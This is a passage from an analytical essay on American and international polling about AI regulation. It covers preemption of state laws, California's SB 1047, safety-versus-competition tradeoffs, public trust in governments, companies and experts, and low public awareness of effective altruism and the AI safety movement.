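| TechNet | One national policy, or 50 state policies | 71% national, 29% state |
| Demand Progress | Should states be allowed to make AI laws? | 52% yes, 35% no |
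| Demand Progress | National minimum plus state rules, or one national standard | 53% minimum, 34% one standard |
| Institute for Family Studies | Block state AI regulation? | 18% support, 55% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute | Bar state rules, allow them until Congress acts, or allow them | 16% bar, 50% until Congress acts, 20% allow |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Who should take the lead? | 52% federal, 15% state, 33% not sure |

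AIPI's question has the advantage of offering a middle option, which half of likely voters chose. These voters can be grouped with either side. AIPI adds them to the 20% who would let states set their own rules, and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. TechNet could just as easily add them to the 16% who would bar state rules, and say that 66% are content for state regulation to end once Congress passes a law.

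These results are compatible. Most people want national rules, and most don't want states blocked from making their own while there are none. Opinion is much less settled on whether states should be able to go further than a national law. In the Annenberg poll, a third of adults said they had no view on which level of government should lead when given that option, which is a reason to read all the other results with caution.

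### One bill, several majorities

Support varied most in polls on a single state bill, California's SB 1047. The legislature considered the bill in 2024, and it would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the largest AI models. A national YouGov poll commissioned by Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, found 80% support (*New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047*, 2024). AIPI's July poll of Californians found 59% in favour and 20% against, as announced in the Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024).

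In August the result reversed. In *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), 28% of likely voters supported the bill and 46% opposed it. Before answering, respondents read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. They also read that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't implement "orders from state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave the state. The description included no argument for the bill and didn't mention safety.

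The following month AIPI wrote a questionnaire jointly with Dean Ball, a policy researcher who opposed the bill. It gave both sides' arguments, including the opponents' claim that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% of 1,018 likely California voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it. These figures are the most trustworthy, because each side had a reason to object to wording that favoured the other. They are also close to AIPI's earlier result, which suggests that the July poll wasn't badly slanted.

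Support was lower than 62% in another question, which told Colson and Ball's respondents which public figures were on each side. Elon Musk and the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were in favour, and the Democratic politicians Nancy Pelosi and London Breed were against. In this question, 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the critics. Among Democrats, 68% had supported the bill in the first question, but 50% sided with its supporters in this one. The two questions differ in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the names.

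### When safety has a price

The majorities reported so far would mean little if they disappeared once safety involved a tradeoff. Pollsters have repeatedly tested two tradeoffs, slower development and losing ground to China.

Mentioning slower development or competition with China doesn't much reduce support for safety measures. In Gallup's poll, 80% accepted slower development. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in December 2025 about eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to AI, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a more direct test, in which the polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority wanted stricter rules even if the US might lose its lead in AI to China. Republicans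 were more divided than other voters, but more of them favoured the rules than opposed them. In March 2025 the firm had found a similar majority for stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive.

People do care about the competition. In the Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and Swartz also reports majority support for keeping the American lead. People want both safety and the lead, and choose safety when a pollster makes them choose. However, a hypothetical choice is easy to make. "Potentially" losing a lead is a vague and distant loss, and it would fall on the country, not on the respondent.

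Support for safety measures can be high even after people read strong arguments against them. In the summer of 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults, who first read a briefing and the strongest arguments on each side, which experts from both sides had checked. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) reports that 79% then favoured a mandatory government test for AI programs that make important decisions about people. Support was slightly higher among Republicans, at 84%, than among Democrats. Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that majorities found four of the five arguments against a proposal of this kind convincing, but larger majorities found the arguments in favour convincing.

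The tests in the Maryland survey are for bias, security flaws and rule-breaking in fields such as banking and health care, so the result is only indirect evidence about views on catastrophic risk. The Program for Public Consultation also surveyed competitive states and districts in 2026 and again found agreement between the parties on most of the AI policies it asked about. *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) explains that the programme had selected policies already popular with both parties. The 2026 surveys can show whether that agreement holds locally, but they are not a fair sample of AI proposals.

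None of these polls tested support for safety measures that would affect respondents personally, such as through a higher subscription fee or a two-year wait for a better medical tool. Rosenblatt's question came closest by mentioning lost jobs and investment, and support collapsed. The question was biased in several other ways, so we can't tell how much of the collapse was due to the jobs. A neutral version would be worth running.

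### Britain and six other countries

In January 2025 YouGov ran a poll in Britain for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) reported the results, and another headline for the article was that Britons want to ban "smarter than human" AI. The AIPI result is a reason to check what alternative to a ban respondents were offered. A majority of Britons could prefer a ban to the existing lack of rules while a larger majority preferred mandatory testing to a ban.

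A cross-national experiment offers a better comparison. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between options with randomly varied features. The options were proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation, would be written by either governments or technology firms, and would apply either nationally or internationally. For example, a respondent might have to choose between a national safety rule written by firms and an international innovation rule written by governments. Each person made nine such choices, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected the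 result.

Proposals aimed at safety won about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%. This 12-point gap is roughly four times the effect of either of the other two features. It understates the preference for safety because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same aim, so one proposal with that aim had to win and the other had to lose. In the remaining 57%, safety must have won about 60% of the time to produce the overall result (0.12 ÷ 0.57 is 0.21, or a split of about 60.5 to 39.5).

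The experiment's 60 to 40 split is a clear preference, but much smaller than Fox News' 80 to 19. This is partly because both options in the experiment were forms of regulation, so people who wanted rules could choose an innovation proposal without giving them up. Inattention also contributed, since about four in ten respondents failed a demanding attention check, though the preference was only slightly stronger among those who passed. People may also give the respectable answer to a direct question, but reveal what they would trade when asked about a package with three features. The experiment is the best available evidence that a large majority for safety in an ordinary poll can include many people whose preference is mild.

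British, German and American respondents were among the strongest supporters of safety. The British also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones. Their average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.4 in the United States and 4.8 in India. The preference for safety was modest in India, and in China it was too small to distinguish from chance. Premise 1 therefore seems at least as well supported in Britain as in America, but it would be wrong to extend it to the whole world.

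Lundgren and Tallberg also compared "elite" respondents with everyone else. The elite favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did, and government over firms more strongly. This is the first sign of a gap in the direction the claim about elites predicts. But they defined the elite as people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, very few of whom have any influence over AI policy. The comparison was also exploratory, not planned in advance, and it concerns policy, not trust.

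### What holds under every wording

In every American poll that offered the option of leaving the most powerful AI systems without binding rules, no more than about a quarter of respondents chose it, whether the pollster called it no regulation, voluntary review, company-led standards or rapid development. Even the Californians who turned against SB 1047 preferred, by two to one, that the federal government rather than the state handle the safe development of AI. Majorities also still support testing before release and some form of mandatory standard when the question includes opponents' arguments, as long as it includes supporters' arguments too.

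Support for a ban or pause depends on the alternative offered, and support for preemption depends on whether the question is about having national rules or blocking state ones. Support for international cooperation also varies with the wording. AIPI found that 55% of American voters favoured shared safety standards with other countries and 26% opposed them, but Fox News found an almost even split, 51% to 49%, between coordinating and acting independently. Wording can even seem to shift responsibility for safety between government and companies. When Verasight asked who should be primarily responsible, 43% said companies and 28% said the government, although someone can hold a company responsible for its product and still want an inspector to check it.

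Premise 1 therefore holds for testing and mandatory standards, but not as a general claim that the public wants what the AI safety movement wants. Mandatory testing gets majority support under almost any fair wording, while a pause gets it only when the alternative is no rules at all.

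## Whom the public trusts to govern AI

People can support safety measures without trusting the movement that proposes them, just as a parent can want monthly school bus inspections and still think the inspector is lazy. The link that Premise 2 draws between support and trust therefore does not always hold.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults from a probability panel in February 2026. It found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. In the full results, only 5% had "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of confidence in the government, and 8% had that much in companies. Most of the rest chose "some".

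Yet in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, which began the same week, 65% thought the government had done too little. Because the two surveys interviewed different people, they can show only a minimum for how many hold both views. The two percentages add up to 132, so at least about 32% of adults must want more regulation from a government they don't expect to regulate well. The same calculation gives a minimum of 51% among Democrats and 14% among Republicans.

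People can consistently hold both views, since a government that has neglected AI has given them a reason to doubt its competence. Some people also doubt its motives. In a December 2025 poll of 1,800 people for Tech Oversight, which opposes preemption, 49% said Big Tech benefited most from the president's AI policies and 7% said ordinary consumers and families did. Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026) also reports that 55% had little or no trust in the Trump administration to regulate AI in a way that protects the public.

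Much of this distrust depends on who is president. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of people with little or no confidence in government regulation of AI rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. In March 2025, two months after the change of president, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats already expressed trust in response to a differently worded Pew question, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*. Confidence in the government is therefore a poor guide to how people would judge a campaign group or a research institute.

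### Why two polls disagree about companies

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent bodies to verify AI systems, got a much more favorable result for companies. Its *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) reports an August and September 2025 survey that asked 2,036 people how much they trusted various groups to ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails.

| Group | Trust | Don't trust |
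|---|---|---|
| Independent subject matter experts | 56% | 33% |
| Independent organisations | 54% | 36% |
| Nonprofit organisations | 51% | 36% |
| Technology companies | 50% | 42% |
| State government agencies | 44% | 47% |
| Federal government agencies | 42% | 49% |
| Elected officials in Washington | 35% | 54% |

Fathom's summary reports that 35% trust "the federal government", but that figure is for elected officials. Trust in federal agencies was higher, at 42%.

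Half of Fathom's respondents trusted technology companies, while 59% of Pew's had little or no confidence in them. The results differ partly because Fathom counts "some" trust as trust, while Pew's headline figure leaves out the 25% who had "some" confidence. Adding them to the 8% with more confidence puts trust at 33% in Pew's poll, still 17 points below Fathom's figure.

The answer scales may account for some of the remaining gap. Pew offered five levels of confidence, and respondents could take the middle one, "some", as neutral. Fathom offered four, two of them favourable. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), conducted at almost the same time as the Pew survey, also used four levels. It found that 47% trusted technology companies to use technology responsibly, which is close to Fathom's result, although the question wasn't specifically about AI.

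Fathom's respondents also seem to like AI more than Pew's. They were more excited than concerned about it, by 36% to 33%, whereas half of Pew's respondents in 2025 were more concerned than excited. The gap between the two groups was probably larger in Fathom's next survey, which ran from 29 January to 4 February 2026. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* reports that 40% were excited and 23% concerned, and that nearly two-thirds used AI at least weekly, up from about half in the previous survey. In Fathom's *AI Governance*, trust in technology companies reached 61%, an 11-point rise in five months. Much of that rise may come from a change in who took part, since Pew found no overall change in confidence in companies between 2024 and 2026.

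Pew is the better source for how many people distrust companies because it uses a probability panel. Fathom's surveys are more useful for ranking whom people trust, since independent experts came first and elected officials last both times. Trust in the experts rose from 56% to 71%, but that increase is as doubtful as the rise in trust in companies.

It's less clear that people distrust government more than companies, as Pew's figures suggest. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) describes a June poll in which voters saw the companies as the greater danger to the country. A voter could hold both views if she fears the companies and thinks the government is too weak to restrain them.

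### Scientists, agencies and nobody

In September and October 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 adults who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organisations came first and national regulatory agencies a very close second, followed by independent scientific organisations and then the companies developing the technology. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) puts the combined share for the two kinds of scientific organisation at around half.

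The high rank of government agencies can be consistent with Pew's 67% because the questions differ. People can think a government agency has the best claim to make decisions about AI without expecting it to make them well. Annenberg's respondents also preferred federal to state leadership on regulation, even though most Americans had little confidence in federal regulation at the time.

69% of respondents included university AI researchers, nonprofit AI researchers or international bodies among the sources they would trust most for guidance on AI safety. University researchers ranked above those at nonprofits. One in five respondents trusted nobody. The full results from the Future of Life Institute show that this answer was more common among people who had never used AI (35%), people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact (30%) and conservatives (29%). It was also somewhat more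 common among those who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do (26%), so the answer doesn't simply reflect ignorance about AI.

These results come from an organisation within the movement, and respondents had already read about the benefits and risks of advanced AI, which may have made expert guidance seem more necessary. But Gallup, which has no stake in the movement, found similar respect for outside expertise. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, cites a Gallup finding that 72% of adults want independent experts to test AI products for safety.

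### Competitive Americans who prefer partnerships

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), a study from the policy research institute RAND, examined what kind of body people would trust with the most powerful AI systems. It surveyed 2,000 adults from RAND's nationally representative panel in March and April 2025. Respondents first rated how important it was for a responsible entity to monitor and oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities. On a ten-point scale, 78% gave a 6 or higher and 48% gave a 10.

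Respondents then chose whom they would trust most "to manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The options, in random order, were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, and no oversight at all. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among respondents who chose one of these six options, more than half picked one of the two partnerships.

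A multinational partnership was more popular with respondents than having their own government in charge, which is surprising given how competitive they were about AI. When asked how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI, 72% gave at least 6 out of 10, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership at least that high.

The researchers also tested whether people who put more weight on monitoring chose different overseers, using a regression that controlled for sex, age, income and views on American and Chinese leadership. Each extra point of importance that people gave to monitoring raised their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 23% (*e*^0.208 = 1.23). The odds rose by about 12% for the US government and fell by about 9% for private firms. A person who rated monitoring at 10 therefore had nearly three times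 the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" as an otherwise similar person who rated it at 5.

This result doesn't clearly show whom people trust to regulate AI. The question covered only who would run a powerful AI system, and a person might trust a partnership to do that and still want a government agency to police it. The list of answers also left out independent experts and nonprofits, so anyone who trusted them most had to choose a partnership, perhaps hoping it would include them, or "none of the above".

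Sex also made a large difference, so it is another possible source of composition effects. Men's odds of choosing private firms over "none of the above" were about 2.6 times women's, and the ratio was about the same for a public-private partnership.

### Do people distrust everyone or trust the experts?

One reading of these polls is that people want rules because they distrust everyone involved. If so, their support for safety tests isn't evidence of what they think of the people who campaign for them. Pew's results fit this reading. So do Quinnipiac University's, in which 76% of adults thought businesses weren't transparent enough about their use of AI and 74% thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate it. The Future of Life Institute's finding that very concerned people are more likely to trust nobody also supports it.

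The RAND regression is evidence against the strongest version of this reading, in which general distrust drives the demand for oversight. The people who most wanted monitoring were more likely to choose a multinational partnership or the US government and less likely to choose private firms, whereas general distrust should have led them to choose "none of the above". This looks like selective distrust. However, the RAND researchers interpret "none of the above" mainly as having no opinion. If they are right, the regression shows that people who care about monitoring have clearer preferences, which is weaker evidence against general distrust. Still, about 70% of the very concerned people in the Future of Life Institute survey trusted someone.

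The results look better for the movement if the public's trust in scientists and independent experts extends to AI safety researchers. Fathom's option for experts included "those from groups representing the public interest", which is close to how many safety advocates would describe themselves. But "independent", "expert" and "public interest" are all flattering, and a third of respondents still did not express trust. Respondents would probably trust an advocacy group less if the pollster described it in less flattering terms.

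Americans also view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center research described in ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*. The research drew on surveys of thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025, and the main reason for the difference was concern about unintended consequences. This may not count against safety researchers, who study those consequences, because respondents could have been thinking of the people who build AI. Still, a good opinion of scientists in general is weak evidence of a good opinion of anyone who works on AI.

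*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) provides an indirect test of whether people who defer to science take their views on AI from researchers who warn of catastrophe. The survey of 2,519 adults measured how far people trust science as a source of knowledge, defer to scientists in public decisions and see science as beneficial. Among high scorers, 75% supported AI research, compared with 50% of low scorers. If high scorers were taking their views from those researchers, we would expect them to be more worried than low scorers, but 48% of high scorers and 53% of low scorers thought AI was very or extremely risky for society. The test is rough because the score includes a belief that science is beneficial, which could itself reduce worry.

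None of the questions reported here names the AI safety movement or any of its organisations. The closest option is "AI researchers at non-profits" in the Future of Life Institute survey, and a respondent who chose it might have been thinking of people who work on medical software. Pollsters who did use names would first have to find out how many people recognised them, including the name "effective altruism". The evidence so far suggests that the public likes experts without a commercial interest, which is the kind of person the movement claims to offer, but whether people would accept that its members fit this description is untested.

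### Rules that companies write

Independence matters because parts of the movement have ties to AI companies, and people don't want those companies to set their own rules. Voters in the AI Policy Institute survey chose between government-led standards and company-led ones, under which companies would also judge their own compliance. They preferred the government-led standards by 62% to 24%, even though the question mentioned the argument that companies understand the technology best. Only 25% of Pew's respondents had even "some" confidence in the government to regulate AI, so many of those who chose government standards probably distrusted both parties and found the government less objectionable.

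People don't want to exclude companies. Gallup found that a majority supported companies working together on shared rules, and in Verasight's poll, more people held companies primarily responsible for safety than held the government responsible. People seem to object to companies evaluating their own work.

People could therefore see a safety researcher at an AI company who proposes a testing standard either as an expert or as part of an industry writing its own rules. A nonprofit whose donors had invested in AI companies could face the same problem. A survey experiment could measure how much this matters by showing everyone the same proposal and randomly attributing it to a university, a nonprofit or an AI company. If support fell sharply when the proposal was attributed to a company, people who want safety measures might well distrust the parts of the movement closest to the industry.

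## Whether the public knows the movement exists

Premise 2, that people who want safety measures do not distrust the movement, might be true only because hardly anyone knows the movement exists.

There appears to be no published poll in which Americans were asked about the AI safety movement by name, or about "doomers", PauseAI or the protesters outside AI companies. The closest substitute is a survey that covers EA, the source of much of the movement's money and staff. This is *Pulse*, a repeated survey of American adults on charity, EA and AI by the research nonprofit Rethink Priorities. The first wave reached 4,890 people between July and September 2024, and the second about 5,600 between February and April 2025. Rethink Priorities recruited people online to fill quotas instead of drawing a random sample. It then modelled how answers varied with traits such as age, sex, education and party,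 and adjusted the results to match the adult population.

### Twelve percent, or one

In both waves, about 12% of adults said they had heard of effective altruism when they saw it in a list of terms. But people also tick terms that merely sound familiar. 8% said they had heard of "globally neutral advocacy", a made-up term that Rethink Priorities had included in the list.

The researchers therefore tested the claims. Anyone who ticked effective altruism had to say whether they had at least a basic understanding of it and, if so, explain it briefly. The strict test required an unmistakable reference to a core idea, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or a career, or to a person or scandal connected with EA. Copied definitions didn't count. A vaguer answer that hinted at the core ideas passed the permissive test. To give invented examples, "finding the charities that save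 the most lives per dollar" should pass the strict test, "thinking carefully about which causes to help" might pass only the permissive one, and "altruism that works" would fail both.

About 1% of adults knew what EA was by the strict test, and 1–2% did by the permissive test. Neither figure changed measurably between the waves.

The tests probably miss a few people who have heard of EA but can't explain it. Responses to the invented term allow a rough estimate that includes them. If 8% of people who have never heard of EA say they have, a total of 12% implies that only about 4% really have (0.04 ÷ 0.92). This assumes that people who are guessing are equally likely to say they have heard of either term, which may be wrong.

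Names connected with the movement do no better. These are the shares who claimed to recognise each one in the second wave, as Rethink Priorities reports:

| Name | Claimed to have heard of it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 62% |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | 20% |
| Effective altruism | 12% |
| "Globally neutral advocacy" (invented) | 8% |
| Longtermism | 5% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom | 1–2% |

About as many people claimed to know of Bostrom as claimed to know of a made-up person on the same list. Few recognised Open Philanthropy, the donor now called Coefficient Giving.

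People inside the movement also describe it as little known. Akshyae Singh, who trains video creators to cover AI safety, says in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that the usual response outside Silicon Valley and Washington is "Who are you guys?" A March 2026 protest in San Francisco against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to the same essay. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. One video that ControlAI paid an established creator to make with it got 1.6 million views.

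That kind of outreach may have made the movement better known since April 2025, when the second wave of *Pulse* ended. Rethink Priorities planned a third wave for later that year, but no results from it appear to be public.

Awareness of EA is also an imperfect measure of awareness of the AI safety movement. The 1% probably understates how many people know of the movement, because someone who has watched a video about rogue AI or read a book about human extinction may know that people campaign on the subject without having heard of effective altruism. But some people who know of EA think of it as a way of choosing charities and don't know it is connected to AI.

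### The opinions of a few dozen people

Most people who know EA like it, though a substantial minority don't. The table combines the two waves with the first-wave details in *Pulse 2024*. The last two rows cover people who had not heard of EA and gave an opinion after reading a short description.

| Group | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Wave 1, passed the strict test | 51% | 38% |
| Wave 1, passed at least the permissive test | 70% | 22% |
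| Wave 2, passed either test | 65–70% | 20–28% |
| Wave 1, read a description | 64% | 9% |
| Wave 2, read a description | 57% | 7% |

The first three rows describe very few people. Only 39 respondents in the first wave passed the strict test, and another 34 passed only the permissive one. Among the 39, positive views led negative ones by 13 points, but the margin of error is about 29 points, so we can't tell which side was ahead. Among all 73, the lead was 48 points, well above the margin of error of about 19.

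An ordinary poll would be much less precise. Of 1,000 respondents, about 10 would know what EA is. The margin of error for 10 people is 1.96 × √(0.25/10), or about 31 points, so if half of them liked EA, the true share among all Americans who know it could be anywhere from 19% to 81%. Reducing the margin to 10 points would require nearly 100 people who know EA, and therefore almost 10,000 respondents.

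Asking only people who say they have heard of effective altruism would still produce an unreliable approval rating. In a poll of 1,000, about 120 people would say they had heard of it, and perhaps 100 of them would be unable to say what it is. The rating could look precise, but it would mostly reflect how people feel about the words "effective" and "altruism".

In a discussion below *Pulse 2024*, the researchers give good reasons not to conclude from the first two rows that people like EA less the better they know it. The strict test measures how sure the researchers can be that a respondent has encountered EA, not how well the respondent understands it, so a specific but badly mistaken answer could pass. Everyone who passed the strict test is also included in the permissive group. Mentioning a scandal was enough to pass the strict test, which makes that group more critical. All nine respondents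 who mentioned the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent supporter of EA, were negative, and they made up more than half of the negative respondents who knew EA.

### What strangers to the idea make of it

Rethink Priorities gave everyone else a description of effective altruists in two short paragraphs. It describes them as using reasoning and evidence to find the best ways of doing good, for example by working out how much different charities achieve per dollar. It ends by mentioning AI as one example of a risk to the long-term future. In the second wave, 36% were neutral after reading it.

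The result shows no sign of hidden hostility, but it is a poor guide to how people would receive the AI safety movement. The description is accurate, but it presents EA in its own terms and mentions none of the objections that academic critics raise. Most of it is about charity, and few people oppose charities that work. Someone could warmly approve of cost-effective malaria nets without noticing the reference to AI.

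Rethink Priorities isn't a neutral observer either. *How many people have heard of effective altruism*, its report on an April 2022 survey, mentions an earlier survey of students that it conducted with the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes EA. *Pulse* also includes advice on how to reach more people. These ties are a reason for caution about the description, which the researchers wrote, but much less so about the awareness results, because an organisation that wanted to flatter EA could have reported only the 12% figure.

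Positive reactions to the description also fell slightly overall between the waves, mainly because people moved to neutral. The drop was largest among Republicans, older people and those with less education. In the second wave, 67% of Democrats were positive and 4% were negative, compared with 50% and 10% of Republicans.

Ratings of causes are more relevant to AI because they don't involve a movement. In the first wave, 40% of respondents rated the importance of ten causes, and the rest said how much they supported donating to each. Cancer research and mental health ranked highest on both measures. AI risk ranked in the bottom half for importance, although people rated nearly every cause closer to "extremely important" than to "not at all important". Republicans and Democrats gave AI risk similar ratings, whereas Democrats averaged 8.7 for climate change and Republicans 5.8. We would expect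 a wider gap on AI risk if the public saw it as the project of a suspect group on one side of politics.

### A quarrel the public doesn't share

*Pulse* also gives a way to see whether ordinary people share the quarrel between the AI safety and AI ethics camps.

In the second wave, 2,818 respondents rated their agreement with statements about AI on a scale from −3 to +3. One said that AI could pose a significant danger to humanity, and another that development should speed up to gain the benefits instead of focusing on the risks. The statement about ethics came in two versions, each shown to half of the group. One simply expressed concern about problems such as biased algorithms and violations of privacy. The other said that these problems deserve more attention than speculative harms. Rethink Priorities reports these averages:

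| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Ethics | 1.4 |
| AI poses significant danger | 1.2 |
| Ethics over speculation | 1.0 |
| AI acceleration | −0.3 |

People who agreed more with "ethics over speculation" also tended to agree more with the statement about danger, which suggests that they didn't see ethics and catastrophe as rival concerns. In the first wave, which used only the contrasting version of the ethics statement, the correlation between the two was 0.49, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the second wave, removing the contrast made the ethics statement more popular and strengthened its correlation with the danger statement. Many people seem to worry about AI in general, including both its present harms and its future dangers.

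Some of the correlation may come from people who agree with whatever they read. But those people would also agree with the acceleration statement, which would raise its correlations with the others. In the first wave, those correlations were negative (−0.34 with danger and −0.18 with ethics), so a habit of agreeing can't explain the whole pattern.

In the first wave, racial groups agreed with the ethics statement about equally, so the distraction argument does not seem to appeal especially to minorities. Only white respondents reliably rated the danger statement higher than the ethics one. Black, Hispanic and Asian respondents agreed with both.

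This matters for the claim about elites because it removes one possible source of public distrust. A scholar of algorithmic bias may resent the AI safety movement for taking money and attention from her field. Somebody who worries about both biased hiring tools and runaway AI has no such reason to resent it. Still, people mildly endorse the critics' priorities when asked, with an average of 1.0 for "ethics over speculation". They agree that present harms should come first, but apparently don't take that as a reason to dismiss the danger of runaway AI.

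Most respondents in the second wave also said they worried about AI "only a little bit" (37%) or "not at all" (19%), which helps explain why so few have looked into who is campaigning about it.

### Anthropic, the name pollsters do ask about

By 2026 pollsters were regularly asking about Anthropic, an AI company with links to the movement. Its founders pledged to be more careful than their rivals, and its early investors included two of the movement's biggest donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. Industry-backed campaign groups accuse the "doomers" of seeking rules that would favour the company.

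*What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) found that 47% of 2,187 registered voters had heard of Anthropic in March, compared with 74% for OpenAI. Only 1.8% claimed to know Moros, an invented company, which suggests that few people were guessing. "Moros" is an unfamiliar word, which may be why it fooled far fewer people than "globally neutral advocacy". Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that 51% of adults had heard of Anthropic's model Claude.

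Familiarity with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is similar, but few people have a view of him. Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) reports that in April 50% of 2,000 adults were not familiar with him, 24% were neither favourable nor unfavourable, 12% were favourable and 13% were unfavourable. Opinion of OpenAI's Sam Altman was more negative, at 18% favourable and 28% unfavourable, according to Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026).

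Anthropic has a good reputation. It ranked 15th in an annual Harris Poll of 100 highly visible brands (Axios, 2026). Its score differed by only one point between Republicans and Democrats, while OpenAI's was 12 points higher among Republicans (The Washington Times, 2026). This is some evidence that attacks on Anthropic as a vehicle for doomers had not turned Republicans against it by May. But the company's reputation may not reflect opinion of the safety movement, since people can admire Anthropic because they find Claude useful, and some of the strictest safety campaigners protest outside its offices.

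Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how easily a poll can prompt people to form an opinion. In early 2026 the company refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In a poll for the technology think tank ITIF (2026), 56% of adults said on 25 February that they had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute. Two weeks later, nearly half of the 1,541 registered voters in Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) sided with Anthropic against the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth. News coverage had increased in between, and some voters would oppose Hegseth in almost any dispute. Even so, many of those who sided with Anthropic had probably given the matter little thought before being polled.

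Pollsters could ask about safety groups the way the AI Policy Institute already asks about Joe Biden and Donald Trump, with "favourable", "unfavourable" and "not sure/never heard of" as possible answers. The combined last option works for presidents, but for a group such as PauseAI it would need to be split to separate people who know the group and are undecided from people who have never heard of it. Including an invented group on the list would show how many people were guessing.

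### No opinion, and what it does to the comparison

Most of the public has no opinion of the AI safety movement. If 1–2% of adults know what EA is and 20–28% of those dislike it, then between two and six adults in a thousand know it and dislike it. Premise 2 is therefore true in the weak sense that few supporters of safety measures distrust the movement. This does not support the stronger claim that the public is on the movement's side, because only about one adult in a hundred knows EA and likes it.

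Because most of the public doesn't know what EA is, it is also easy to exaggerate how hostile elites are. Suppose that every congressional aide knows what EA is, and that a quarter of the people who know what it is distrust it, among aides and the public alike. A poll would find that 25% of aides distrust EA, compared with well under 1% of the public. Aides would appear at least fifty times as hostile only because more of them had heard of it.

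Smaller differences in awareness have the same effect. Rethink Priorities suggests that awareness at elite American universities could average more than 10%. If the share of critics among people who know EA were the same there as in the general public, distrust would be at least five times as common at these universities.

A fair comparison would therefore be between elites and members of the public who also know the movement. These people are more likely than other adults to be highly educated, well paid and between 25 and 45, and men are two to three times as likely as women to be among them. They resemble elites in several of the ways that produce composition effects. In the first wave of *Pulse*, the largest group of them available to question was 73 people.

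## AI experts and the public on the same questions

Premise 4 holds that elites distrust the movement more than the public does because of their position. AI researchers are the easiest elite group to test, because several survey teams have put matched questions to them and to ordinary Americans. Those questions cover AI, rules for AI and, in one case, the companies that make it, but not the movement itself. The answers can therefore show a difference in outlook but give only hints about distrust of the movement.

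### A wide gap on benefits and almost none on regulation

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared 5,410 adults from a probability panel with 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. Both groups answered between August and October 2024.

| Answer | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
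| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 15% | 51% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| More worried about too little regulation than too much | 56% | about 60% |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | 53% | 62% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

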